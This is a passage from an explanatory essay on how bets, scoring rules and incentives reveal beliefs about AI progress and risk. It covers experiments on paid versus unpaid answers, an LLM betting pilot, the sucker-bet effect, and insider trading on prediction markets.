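| 5% | 1% | 0.06 bits | about 73 |
| 60% | 30% | 0.28 bits | about 16 |
| 90% | 10% | 2.54 bits | 2 |

Two people who disagree as sharply as in the last row could settle the matter quickly, but such disagreements are hard to find. Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he too could make a surprising prediction, but they found no clear disagreement that would be settled in time. Yudkowsky said he had already named several dramatic events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as someone spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano didn't expect that to happen until after the world had faced the main danger from AI.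 He would have preferred a larger portfolio of bets, and wrote that events usually weaken a worldview slightly rather than refute it.

The wagers also have to be independent. A set of 87 wagers on AI test scores might provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones, because their outcomes could share a cause, just as one trend in computing power could lead all five benchmarks to exceed their targets.

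Chance also affected the IMO result. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold medals revealed little about progress in AI, because the 2025 problems were an unusual mix. An IMO usually has two hard problems, but this one had a single, extremely hard one. The other five, which the systems solved, were no harder than problems AI could already solve. By the ratings that Epoch AI uses, only one other contest since 2000 had so many problems at or below that level. Both systems might have missed gold on a more typical set, although a harder contest would probably have had a lower threshold for gold.

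Christiano had expected that in some years an AI could reach gold on problems that routine calculation could solve, and he raised his probability because the claim covered four contests. In 2022 he called the wager mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. The medal is therefore better evidence about his forecast for the IMO than about his view of how AI will develop, which was the subject of the original argument.

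### What changes when nobody pays

With points or credit, Ruth and Owen don't have to lock up money for years, and neither can default on a debt. It also doesn't matter whether dollars keep their value in a world with advanced AI. Losing points doesn't make Ruth poorer, so a dislike of financial risk no longer pulls her answers towards one half. But if AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to give her credit, so she still needs a stand-in question for extinction.

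Stating a probability for points or credit doesn't use up anything, but a bet in play money can tie up a trader's balance. One trader who bet against an AI gold medal on Manifold in 2022 complained that the market would tie up their funds for years. Commenters on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* discussed remedies that wagers for points or credit don't need: small interest-free loans, loans against the value of long-term bets, extra markets on what the price would be in a few months, and a fee on idle balances.

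Attitudes to risk matter again if people care about their rank. Suppose Ruth is 0.9 bits behind Owen with one wager left, and both believe the claim has a 50% chance of being true. If she states 50%, she will certainly finish behind. If she states 95%, she gains 0.93 bits when the claim is true, so she has an even chance of overtaking him. Under a proper scoring rule, honesty maximises her expected score, but not necessarily her chance of winning.

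Reputation also matters, and may matter more without money to outweigh it. Christiano had begun the argument with a much more extreme view, and he admitted in 2025 that a desire for consistency had probably pushed his final figure down. Stating 10% instead of 8% would have reduced his loss by about a third of a bit.

A ledger protects against selective memory only if people enter their predictions before they know the results. After the IMO result, *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quoted Mikhail Samin, who had bet in 2023 that AI was more than 70% likely to win gold by 2027. People whose similar predictions failed have less reason to mention them. Alexander Wei of OpenAI did mention a failed prediction when he announced his company's score. He recalled predicting in 2021 that AI would reach only 30% on the MATH benchmark by July 2025, and thinking everyone else was too optimistic.

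Carelessness is harder to deal with. Someone who would research a $1,000 bet for a week may spend a minute on a wager for points. They can also abandon an embarrassing ledger and start a new one under another name. If an hour's thought would have moved Ruth from 8% to the correct 16%, skipping it lowers her score by 0.05 bits on average, a difference that could take years of wagers to notice.

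## Whether people answer differently when nothing is paid

Paying people for accuracy gives them a reason to answer honestly and to think harder. If neither effect changes their answers much, a tracked wager works almost as well without money. Researchers have tested whether payment changes answers, mostly with surveys and laboratory games, and more recently with language models.

### Party loyalty in survey answers

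Democrats and Republicans often disagree about plain facts, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, asked how much of this is "partisan cheerleading", meaning answers given to support one's side. Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013) describes the first of their two experiments. A control group answered factual questions about politics. Another group answered the same questions and was entered in a raffle for an Amazon gift card, with a chance of winning that depended on how many answers were right. The gap between the parties was large in the control group, as usual, and smaller in the raffle group.

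Bullock and colleagues also paid people for answering "don't know". They report that small payments for correct and "don't know" answers sharply reduced the gap, and conclude that the parties' disagreement about facts may be more illusory than real. Their respondents knew little about politics but often recognised that they didn't know.

An invented example shows why the two payments have different effects. Suppose unemployment rose under a Republican president, and 40% of each party know it. Of those who don't know, 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans guess that it rose. Without payment, half of the Republicans who know it rose say it fell.

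| What the survey pays for | Democrats who say "rose" | Republicans who say "rose" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82% | 38% | 44 points |
| Correct answers | 82% | 58% | 24 points |
| Correct answers and "don't know" | 40% | 40% | 0 |

Paying for correct answers gets Republicans who know the answer to give it, but those who don't know still guess in their party's favor. They stop only when "don't know" pays better than a guess.

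Paying for "don't know" can also hide disagreement. If a correct answer earns $1 and "don't know" earns 60 cents, a Democrat who is 55% sure that unemployment rose and a Republican who is 55% sure that it fell will both take the 60 cents. The survey will show no gap between them, although their credences differ by 10 percentage points. Asking for probabilities avoids this problem, which matters for AI because many people are far from certain either way.

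Money may not be necessary. In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) ran two surveys about economic conditions with nationally representative samples. Paying for accuracy and showing an on-screen appeal to be accurate each significantly reduced the differences between the parties. Their explanation is that many partisans treat a factual question about the economy as a request for their opinion unless motivated to do otherwise. Asking Ruth and Owen to record honest probabilities in a ledger is a similar appeal. Both treatments had an effect, but that doesn't mean an appeal works as well as money.

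People who argue about AI in public also take sides. A campaigner may say that AI will probably kill everyone, and an investor may say that it certainly won't, partly to show which side they are on. The surveys suggest that some of this difference would disappear if both had to answer for their accuracy. For questions about politics, these experiments support Tabarrok's claim that even small bets change what people say.

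The result may not extend to AI. Some survey respondents already knew the right answer, and payment gave them a reason to reveal it. Payment can't do the same for whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2040, because nobody knows. Paid respondents may also give the answer they expect the researchers to mark as correct. A Republican who distrusts the official unemployment figures can still win the gift card by repeating them, in which case the gap in answers shrinks more than the gap in beliefs.

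People may also disagree more sincerely about AI than about unemployment. In the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration, the worried participants and the sceptics were still far apart after eight weeks of explaining their reasons to each other. Loyalty to a side could explain part of that gap, but probably not most of it.

### Paid and unpaid answers in the laboratory

Laboratory games usually give people little reason to take sides, so they are a better test of whether payment makes people more careful. Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015), in *Belief elicitation*, compared unpaid answers with answers under five payment methods. Participants played an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Before learning the result, proposers stated how likely the other player was to accept each of six possible splits, and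 responders stated how likely each split was to be proposed.

Unpaid answers were as accurate as paid ones and did equally well on additivity, the requirement that the probabilities of an event and its opposite total 100%. Paid answers better predicted what the same people did in the game. An earlier version of the paper, *Belief Elicitation*, reports no differences among the five payment methods.

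Economists interpret this result in opposite ways. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, cite it among the evidence that paying for beliefs works better than just asking. Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021), in *Experimental methods*, review the same study and several others, and find no reliable evidence that complicated payment rules systematically do better than asking. They disagree partly about what counts as better. Payment didn't make answers more accurate, but it did make them match people's actions somewhat more closely. Accuracy matters to an organisation that wants good forecasts, while someone who wants to know what Ruth believes should care more about whether her answers match her actions. Charness and colleagues note that even the paid answers predicted only about 30% of choices, compared with about 17% for picking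 one of the six splits at random.

A study by Sonnemans and Offerman, which Charness and colleagues describe, measured effort directly. Participants estimated how much of a hidden wheel of fortune was blue, and could spin it up to 20 times before answering. Those paid for accuracy under the Brier rule gave almost the same average answers as those who earned nothing for accuracy, and didn't spin the wheel more often. The unpaid group spun slightly more at first, but the difference was not significant and soon disappeared.

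Boredom may matter more in longer tasks. Massoni and colleagues had people judge which of two circles contained more dots and state how confident they were, over 100 trials. Some unpaid participants left their confidence at the default of 75%. A payment method based on comparing lotteries gave better results than no payment, but paying by the Brier rule gave worse results than no payment on almost every measure. Under the Brier rule, answers bunched at 50%, which Charness and colleagues attribute to risk aversion, and at 100%, which they attribute to confusion.

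In another study, by Wang, people watched five rounds of a game and then predicted a player's next moves. The paid predictions were further from 50% than the unpaid ones and correlated slightly better with the player's moves, though the correlation was still only 0.077. Wang counted the greater distance from 50% in favor of payment, but Charness and colleagues object that someone who answers close to 50% may just be honestly unsure.

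Ability also seems to matter. Burfurd and Wilkening asked participants to work out which of two buckets some balls came from, and found no overall difference in accuracy between paid and unpaid answers. Payment helped participants who were better at statistical reasoning. When the balls carried no information, so that the right answer was the starting probability, unpaid answers were more accurate, especially among less able participants.

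Charness and colleagues suspect that payment would work better if it were easy to understand. For example, an experimenter could ask how many of ten people will make a certain choice and pay a fixed prize for the exact number. For AI, the question might be how many of ten benchmark records will be broken within a year. The rule takes one sentence to explain, but it reveals only the number a person thinks most likely, not how sure they are. Few researchers have compared such simple payments with complicated ones or with no payment.

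### When people see how the payment works

Danz and colleagues tested whether understanding a payment rule makes people more honest. They used the lottery version of the Brier rule, which Harrison and colleagues had used to remove the effect of risk aversion. Participants saw the chance, such as 8 in 10, that a computer had picked a red urn instead of a blue one, and then stated how likely red was. To answer honestly, they only had to repeat the number on the screen. The better the answer, the higher their chance of winning $8.

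Each version of the experiment had about 60 students. All of them heard that an honest answer would give them the best chance of winning. One group also saw their exact chances for any answer they considered. The table shows some of these chances when red has a probability of 80%.

| Stated chance of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
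| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Among students who saw these numbers, 41.5% of answers were false, meaning that they differed from the probability on the screen, compared with 21.7% among students who didn't see the numbers. The difference was larger when the true probability wasn't 50%, with 52.8% false among students who saw the numbers and 20.3% among those who didn't.

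More than half of the false answers in the first of these groups lay between the truth and 50%. Several students explained that they liked having a 75% chance of winning whatever happened. Risk aversion doesn't seem to be the reason, since their measured attitudes to risk didn't predict who misreported. Danz and colleagues suggest that some students had trouble combining the two chances into one, while others were willing to accept a slightly lower chance of winning in the likely case in return for a much higher chance in the unlikely one.

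Giving students a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning reduced false answers only partly, to 32.5%, and this improvement could have been random variation. In another version, students saw no numbers while answering but learned after each round what chance of winning they had earned. Their rate of false answers rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

The average false answer in the group with full information was off by about 17 percentage points, enough to turn a credence of 20% into a report of 37%. The problem could be worse for unlikely events. If Ruth thinks an AI milestone has a 1% chance of happening but says 11%, her overall chance of the prize drops only from 99% to 98%. If the milestone does happen, her chance of winning is 21% instead of 2%. If she wants some protection in either case, she gives up little to get it, but the probability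 she states is 11 times the one she believes.

These errors can change what a study appears to show. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on why men enter competitions more often than women. Without the numbers, men were more overconfident than women, and this helped explain the difference in entry, as in the original. With the numbers, the gap in confidence disappeared.

The experiment shows that a rule can be proper and still push people away from truthful answers, which weakens the case for using lottery payments to correct AI bets. It doesn't show that unpaid answers are more honest, because both groups earned money. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards the middle, but they didn't test new participants.

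Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, reports a similar result for a payment method that resembles the equivalent-bet test with real prizes. A person states a probability, and a computer draws a random number. If the number is higher than the stated probability, the person gets a lottery whose chance of winning equals the number. Otherwise, they win if the event happens. Telling people how the payment worked increased false answers. Sun attributes this to misunderstanding rather than lack of effort, because people spent the same time on the tasks whether or not they were told. In a later review of such tests, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, conclude that the most popular payment rules discourage truthful answers.

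### Paying when nobody will know the outcome

All of these payment rules require somebody to find out what happened, so none of them works for a question about human extinction.

Charness and colleagues describe a method by Drazen Prelec, the Bayesian truth serum, that pays people without waiting for the outcome. Each person gives an opinion and also predicts how common every possible opinion will be in the group. They earn one score for predicting the group's answers accurately. A second score, for their own opinion, is

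log(x/y),

where x is the share of the group that gave the same opinion and y is the group's average prediction of that share. (The average is geometric.) The formula rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

Suppose 100 AI researchers say whether they think the risk of human extinction from AI is above 10%. On average, they predict that 20% will say yes and 80% no, but 30 say yes and 70 no. Those who said yes score ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41, and those who said no score ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13.

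People have a reason to be honest because they tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think. A worried researcher therefore expects worry to be more common than the rest of the group predicts, so she expects to score higher by saying yes. This requires that the group is large, that people believe the others are honest, and that any two people with the same opinion draw the same conclusion about how common it is. The last condition could easily fail, because worried researchers at an AI company and at a university might have very different ideas about what their colleagues think.

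Charness and colleagues doubt that participants could work out why honesty pays under this method. Experimenters usually tell them that it does. Weaver and Prelec, for example, told participants that an MIT professor had invented the scoring method and published it in *Science*. If people answer honestly because they trust that statement, the payment works partly as an appeal, like the one on Prior and colleagues' screens. Even if everyone answers honestly, the method shows only what the researchers believe and doesn't test whether they are right.

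### Play money for traders and language models

It is hard to learn how money affects a prediction market by comparing a real-money market with a play-money one. For example, the real-money and play-money markets on an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad had different rules for deciding which bets won, so the gap between them is weak evidence about whether money made traders more accurate. A fair test would use the same wording and judge for both markets and assign traders to them at random.

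Random assignment would still leave out how traders get the money they bet with, which matters outside the laboratory. In a real-money market, a trader can move the price with a fortune earned elsewhere, while in a play-money market the largest balances tend to belong to people who have traded well or often. Play money could therefore give good forecasters more influence, even if each of them tries less hard.

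Experiments on language models cost less than experiments on people. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), six models answered 100 mathematics and logic questions, and three other models, from the Grok, Mistral and Qwen families, predicted whether each answer would be correct. The predictors saw descriptions of the six models but not their names, and learned the results after each round of 25 questions. In nine runs, they only answered yes or no. In another nine, they started with a million fictional coins and bet between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds. Each set of nine runs produced 5,400 predictions.

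| Round | Correct predictions without coins | Correct predictions with coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.4% | 75.3% |
| 2 | 74.7% | 79.1% |
| 3 | 80.0% | 84.4% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 87.2% |
| All rounds | 79.1% | 81.5% |

The overall difference of 2.4 percentage points was not statistically significant (p = .089). If the coins had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear about 9% of the time. Runs with coins improved significantly more between the first and last rounds, by 12.0 points compared with 2.9 without them (p = .011). This is partly because the runs with coins started lower. If they had started at 79.4%, like the others, and ended where they did, they would have improved by about 8 points.

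The predictors also didn't need to learn much. Four of the six models answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, and the other two answered 22% and 38%. Always predicting success for the four strong models and failure for the two weak ones would have been right 86% of the time. The predictors with coins reached about that level only in the final round, and they may mainly have been quicker to identify the two weak models.

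Todasco considers the size of the bets more important than the accuracy. Of 170 bets of at least 40,000 coins, 168 (98.8%) were correct, compared with 73.9% of 871 bets of 1,000 coins or less. Todasco reports no statistical test, but the pattern is strong and suggests that a bet provides information that a plain yes or no does not.

Some of the pattern may come from the passage of time. The average balance had grown to 4.3 million coins by the start of the last round, so the models could afford larger bets when they had also become more accurate. The other group also wasn't asked for percentages, so the experiment can't show that betting reveals confidence any better than asking for it. A percentage would be easier to use, since a bet of 20,000 coins doesn't correspond to any particular probability.

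Besides the coins, Todasco's conditions differed in how the instructions described the predictor, as a "careful forecaster" in one and an "expert gambler and forecaster" in the other. That difference alone could have affected the answers. The nine runs came from only three models, and two of the Grok runs with coins had identical accuracy in every round, so the nine runs provide less evidence than nine unrelated forecasters would. Todasco calls the study a pilot and recommends repeating it on a larger scale with proper scoring rules. Because the coins were fictional and a model can't spend them, the study is better evidence about the effect of instructions than about the effect of payment.

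### From short tasks to long forecasts

Payment seems to have mattered more in the surveys than in the laboratory studies, possibly because partisans in the surveys could support their side with a false answer, while people estimating the color of a wheel gained nothing from one. If so, payment should matter more for a public figure making claims about AI to supporters than for a researcher filling in an anonymous questionnaire.

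Complexity may also help explain why the raffle narrowed the partisan gap while the lottery increased false answers. In the raffle, people only had to understand that more correct answers meant a better chance of winning, while in the lottery they had to weigh two changing chances against each other. This fits Charness and colleagues' guess that simple payments work better than complicated ones, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to confirm it.

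None of these studies asked about AI decades from now. Their questions had answers that the experimenters already knew or would soon learn. A more relevant experiment could ask questions about AI that can be settled within a year, and randomly assign people to be offered money for accuracy, offered points, or only asked to be accurate. If the answers of worried people and sceptics were closer together when money was at stake, that would be evidence of cheerleading.

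We couldn't learn much about forecasts for 2050 from even that experiment, because a distant payment is worth so little today. Suppose a sponsor promises Ruth up to $100 under the Brier rule, payable in 2050, and she could earn 5% a year on her money. If she believes the probability is 20% but reports 30%, she expects to lose $1 in 2050, which is worth about 31 cents in 2026. The sponsor would have to offer about $320 to give her the same incentive as $100 paid at once.

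## The sucker-bet effect

The sponsors of those experiments gained nothing when someone answered badly, but the opponent who puts up the money in an ordinary bet does gain. A sucker bet is one whose odds are worse than they look. Suppose a stranger offers to bet you, at even odds, that he can name the playing card in your hand. With 52 cards in the pack, the odds look excellent for you, but he probably wouldn't offer them unless he had a way of knowing your card.

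An offer to bet is evidence about what the person making it knows. The sucker-bet effect is the gap between a person's credence and the odds they will accept, which arises because they suspect that whoever offers the bet knows more than they do.

### How an offer changes the price

Suppose Ruth's credence is 30% that an AI company will release a new model by the end of June. Owen, who only ever bets against such claims, offers to sell her a ticket that pays $1 if the release happens. Ruth thinks that one potential seller in five knows the company's plans and offers only tickets that will lose. The other four know nothing and would make the offer anyway. She therefore has an 80% chance of getting the offer if the release is coming, and is certain to get it if it isn't. By Bayes' theorem, her credence after the offer should be

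(0.3 × 0.8)/(0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) = 0.24/0.94,

or about 26%. If Priya, who only bets on releases happening, offers to buy the ticket and is just as likely to know the answer, Ruth's credence should rise to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8), or about 35%.

So Ruth will buy at 26 cents or less and sell at 35 cents or more. She refuses to trade at any price in between, including 30 cents, which matches her credence before anyone approached her. An observer who sees her refuse to buy at 28 cents will wrongly conclude that her credence was below 28%, and one who sees her refuse to sell at 33 cents will wrongly conclude that it was above 33%.

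If a share k of potential counterparties know the answer, an offer to sell multiplies Ruth's odds by 1 − k, and an offer to buy divides them by 1 − k.

| Share who know the answer | Most Ruth will pay | Least she will sell for |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 cents | 30 cents |
| 5% | 29 cents | 31 cents |
| 20% | 26 cents | 35 cents |
| 50% | 18 cents | 46 cents |
| 90% | 4 cents | 81 cents |

The gap is wider if people can choose which side to offer, because anyone who knows the answer can then always find a winning bet. If one person in five knows the answer and the others pick a side at random, Ruth's two prices become 22 and 39 cents.

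The size of the stake matters too, because a person who offers a large bet has probably looked into the question. Rischel (2019), in *Bets and updating*, asks whether someone who thinks an election is evenly balanced should accept 2 to 1 odds from a stranger for $10, and then for $10,000. If Ruth thinks 5% of those who offer $10 bets know the answer, and 50% of those who offer $10,000 bets do, the most she will pay per dollar of prize falls from 29 cents to 18 cents. Large stakes give people a reason to think carefully, but they also make this distortion worse.

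### When both sides know something

*Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information* (Morris, 1997) analyses bets between two people who each have some private evidence. An outsider sets the price, so neither person can learn anything about the other's evidence from it. The two decide simultaneously whether to accept, and the bet goes ahead only if both do.

In Morris's main example, each person's evidence is a number between 0 and 1, and high numbers are more likely if the claim is true. A number of exactly one half is equally likely either way, so it leaves a person's credence unchanged. Suppose Ruth starts with a credence of 75% and Owen with 25%, and a $1 ticket is priced at 50 cents. In Morris's solution, Ruth buys if her number is at least one half, and Owen sells if his is at most one half. Owen's number is that low with probability 1/4 if the claim is true and 3/4 if it is false, so his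 willingness to sell lowers Ruth's odds from 3:1 to 1:1. If her own number is one half, she will pay at most 50 cents, although her credence would be 75% on her own evidence alone.

People have to disagree strongly before they bet. With evidence of this kind, Ruth's odds must be more than four times Owen's. The 60% and 30% they entered in their ledger for the research test wouldn't be enough, because her odds of 1.5 are only 3.5 times his odds of 0.43.

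Morris shows more generally that if the strength of the evidence varies smoothly enough, each person has a highest buying price and a lowest selling price, and the credence that their own evidence supports lies between them. Better information on either side tends to widen the gap. If the evidence comes in discrete steps, there may be no single cutoff price. In another of his examples, each person gets a good or bad signal that is right two times in three. A bettor who starts with a credence of 5/6 and gets a bad signal will buy at 70 cents from an opponent who starts at 1/2, refuse at 60 cents, and buy again at 55. At 70 cents, the opponent sells whatever signal they got. At 60 cents, they sell only after a bad one, which lowers the bet's value to the buyer by more than the 10 cents saved.

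If two people, Ruth and Owen, start from the same credence and differ only in their private evidence, they won't bet at any price. For every combination of evidence on which both would accept a bet, Owen loses whatever Ruth gains. Because they started with the same probabilities, they agree on Ruth's average gain across all those combinations, so they can't both expect to profit. Morris credits this result to Sebenius and Geanakoplos and notes that it is closely related to the no-trade theorem, which Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey published in 1982.

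So if Ruth and Owen reason this way, care only about the money, and still bet, their bet shows that they would disagree about AI even after pooling all their evidence. But real people also bet to hedge or to get attention, and they may underestimate how much their opponent knows.

### Bets that change the belief they measure

The founders of the betting method knew about this problem. Ramsey compared proposing a bet to measuring an electric field by introducing a charge, which disturbs the field. In a footnote he added in 1964, de Finetti acknowledged that people who accept bets may have better information than the person whose belief is being measured.

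Rabinowicz and Eriksson point out that Owen may show that he knows something by offering a bet or by accepting one from Ruth. Ruth's own behavior can also be evidence. If she is confident that she isn't a gambler and someone offers her a bet on it, accepting would give her a reason to be less confident.

Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb reply that the simple cases are not a problem, because the odds a person accepts still match their credence after the offer. In the June example, Ruth pays up to 26 cents, and by then her credence is 26%. Rabinowicz and Eriksson answer that the bet was supposed to reveal what she believed before the offer.

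They also describe a case where even the later credence doesn't match. A bookmaker asks Ruth to agree to a price and tells her only afterwards whether she is buying or selling. His offer gives her no evidence either way, so her credence stays at 30%, but she suspects he will choose the side that wins. Suppose again that one bookmaker in five knows the answer and the others choose at random. At a price of 30 cents, the informed ones cost her 42 cents on average and the others cost her nothing, so she expects to lose 8.4 cents per ticket. No price makes the bet acceptable, because even at a price of zero, where her expected loss is smallest, it is 6 cents.

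This case undermines de Finetti's procedure, which requires a person to name one price and either buy or sell at it. If Ruth has to bet against such bookmakers, naming zero will cost her less than naming her true credence.

### Disliking bets one knows little about

People may also refuse both sides of a bet because they feel ignorant, even if nobody can take advantage of them. In Daniel Ellsberg's classic example, one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. When offered $100 for drawing a ball of a given color, many people don't mind which color they bet on but strictly prefer to draw from the first urn. No single credence that a ball from the second urn will be red explains this preference, because at least one color must have a probability of 50% or more.

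Suspicion doesn't explain it either, since the person chooses freely from all four bets and whoever filled the urn can't influence the choice. Morris suggests that people are applying a sensible rule of thumb where it doesn't apply. Someone who asks for odds at which you will bet either way is usually about to exploit you, so people become wary even in the rare cases when nobody can exploit them.

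Psychologists have found that the dislike of unknown odds depends on how competent people feel. Chip Heath and Amos Tversky reported in 1991 that people preferred betting on their own judgement to betting on an equally likely chance event when they thought they knew the subject well, and preferred the chance event when they didn't. Craig Fox and Tversky found in 1995 that the preference for known odds largely disappeared when people considered a bet with unknown odds by itself.

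An experimenter could separate the two motives by letting Ruth choose one of three free tickets: one that pays if the June release happens, one that pays if it doesn't, and one that pays if a coin lands heads. If her credence in the release is 30%, she should choose the ticket against it, which she thinks has a 70% chance of paying. If she prefers the coin ticket, she dislikes betting where she feels ignorant, because the experimenter can't be setting a trap when the ticket is free and she chooses it herself.

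The equivalent-bet test also removes suspicion, because it uses an imagined dial and has no opponent, but it doesn't remove the dislike of unknown odds. Ruth might think a claim is 30% likely and still prefer a dial with a 27% chance of winning to a bet on the claim, because she knows the dial's odds. The test would then understate her credence.

Ruth's suspicion should fade if Owen obviously knows as little as she does, but a feeling of incompetence about AI would remain. Nobody knows what the world will be like in 2040, so when a bet is about that, feeling incompetent is probably the more common reason for refusing both sides.

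### "Bet or update"

Some advocates of betting accept that offers carry information and derive a rule from this, "bet or update". Suppose someone flips a coin, looks at it, and offers to risk $9 against your $1 that it landed heads. Under the rule, you can take the bet or raise your probability of heads to at least 90%, but you can't refuse and still say 50%.

Ruth follows this rule when she turns down a ticket at 28 cents because her credence has fallen from 30% to 26%. The rule keeps her refusal consistent with her current belief, so the refusal correctly shows that her credence is now below 28%. But nobody can work out the original 30% from her refusal without knowing how many sellers she thinks are informed.

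It also has exceptions. Ruth should refuse to bet with the bookmaker who hides which side he will take, and she should keep her credence at 30%. If a stranger offers her very good odds on the June release, she may suspect that the wording contains a trick or that he won't pay, but neither would be evidence about the company's plans.

Rischel gives a stranger counterexample with two superintelligent beings that can predict both the election and how Ruth will respond. One mainly wants her money, so it offers only bets that she will accept and lose. The other mainly wants to mislead her, so it offers only bets that she will refuse and that will make her beliefs less accurate. Ruth doesn't know which of them is offering the bet. If she accepts, it is probably the first, and she will lose. If she refuses, it is probably the second, so she shouldn't update on the offer. She ends up refusing a bet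 that she believes is excellent.

An AI company that wants the public to think its models are safe could offer long odds on their safety for a few hundred dollars and treat any losses as advertising. Rischel notes that someone who adopts the other side's probability whenever they are offered a five-cent bet is very easy to fool, even though they are hard to exploit by betting.

The writer gwern, commenting on Rischel's post, describes how bookmakers limit well-informed customers to small bets and then adjust their own odds according to what those customers back. The bookmakers pay a little for the information and avoid large losses.

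### What a refusal shows

Caplan wrote on Econlib (2016) that intellectuals who won't back their opinions with money are "tricksters, frauds, phonies, eels, and blowhards". In *Beating the Odds*, he describes people who said they were sure a Democrat would win the 2008 presidential election, turned down a bet at 100 to 1, and then offered even odds. His preferred explanation is that the risk of losing money makes people briefly admit how little they know. He also considers hard bargaining, the convenience of even odds, and a feeling that only even odds are fair. He doesn't consider that they may have suspected he knew more than they did.

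Someone who claims to be nearly certain can't easily justify refusing a bet by saying that the other side may know the answer. A person who is 99% sure should refuse to risk $5 to win $1 only if they think that at least about 95% of the people who would offer that bet know the answer. A person who is only 60% sure can refuse a bet at even odds if they think that just over a third know. A refusal is therefore strong evidence against a claim of near certainty, at least when neither side has inside information, but weak evidence against a moderate opinion.

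Caplan's success makes it harder to infer what people believe from their refusal to bet with him. Scott Sumner, writing for Econlib, observes that Caplan had made several dozen bets and won almost all of them, many against people who took foolish positions. An offer from someone with that record is a reason to think again, so some of the refusals that annoy him may be sensible. But people who refuse for this reason should also stop saying they are sure.

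Sumner is an example of a sincere person who doesn't bet. Before the 2024 US presidential election, he publicly gave Donald Trump a 75% chance of winning and a 50% chance of winning the popular vote. He recalls that betting markets had these chances at 60% to 65% and 25% to 30%. At those prices, a bet that paid $1 if Trump won the popular vote would have cost him 30 cents or less and been worth 50 cents to him, but he didn't buy one. He dislikes setting up accounts and chasing people for payment, expects hostile readers to pester him with further bets, and would want to consult his wife before risking a large sum. Anyone who took his refusal to bet as a sign that he didn't believe his forecast would have been wrong.

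Offering a bet can also make a person look bad. Hanson, who has spent much of his career promoting bets, suggests in *Why Do Bets Look Bad?* that the person can seem greedy, impulsive or too eager for a fight. Betting can also seem to favor whoever has more money. In most company, then, the fact that someone hasn't offered a bet is weak evidence of how confident they are.

One reader of Caplan's 2016 post made a more serious argument for betting. If people are too unsure of a claim to risk their own money on it, he wrote, they shouldn't support laws that restrict other people's freedom because of it. This argument overlooks the sucker-bet effect. Ruth refuses to buy at 30 cents because the seller profits if she is wrong and may know that she is. A safety rule has no such seller, so she can consistently turn down the ticket and support a precaution that a 30% risk would justify, though she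 should still ask whether the people proposing the rule know something she doesn't.

### Insiders at AI companies

Staff at AI companies often know about release dates and test results before the public does, and some appear to have bet on them. In February 2026, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets such as Polymarket, where people use cryptocurrency to bet on future events. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes the report, the company did not disclose the employee's name or the trades.

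Public trading records suggest that the problem may be wider. According to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), the analytics firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts around events at OpenAI. Thirteen new accounts placed more than $309,000 in trades hours before OpenAI unveiled its web browser. Another new account made over $16,000 by betting on Sam Altman's return after the board removed him as chief executive in November 2023. The accounts are pseudonymous, so the pattern doesn't prove that insiders made the trades.

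A case at Google shows how such trading might work, though it concerned search rankings rather than AI. US prosecutors allege that a Google engineer made more than $1.2 million on Polymarket by using the company's unpublished list of the year's most searched people. WCBI's *Google employee charged with using confidential search data to make $1.2 million* (2026) reports that he allegedly bet on the rapper Kendrick Lamar to rank first, then placed new bets when the internal data put the singer d4vd ahead. CryptoPotato's *Google Engineer Accused of Turning Secret Search Data Into a $1.2M Polymarket* reports that he bet on d4vd about three hours after looking at the data, when the market gave d4vd almost no chance. In September 2026, the engineer's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*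 (2026).

The buyer must have looked like a fool to anyone selling tickets on d4vd. Hyun Song Shin's earlier study of British horse racing, which Morris describes, explains why sellers should be most careful in such cases. A bet on an unlikely outcome conveys more information than a bet on a likely one, so the gap between buying and selling prices should be wider for long shots.

Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says that Polymarket and its rival Kalshi had courted insiders as a source of "signal". Insiders' trades can make a price more accurate, which helps someone who wants a forecast. But they make the market worse at showing what people believe, because the price then reflects what a few employees know, while outsiders with honest opinions stay away or demand better odds.

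The damage should be greatest for questions about a particular company in the next few months, because insiders can answer them. These are also among the easiest stand-in questions to settle. No employee knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2040, though someone who has seen an unreleased model may have better evidence about it than Ruth has.

### Writing the terms and controlling the outcome

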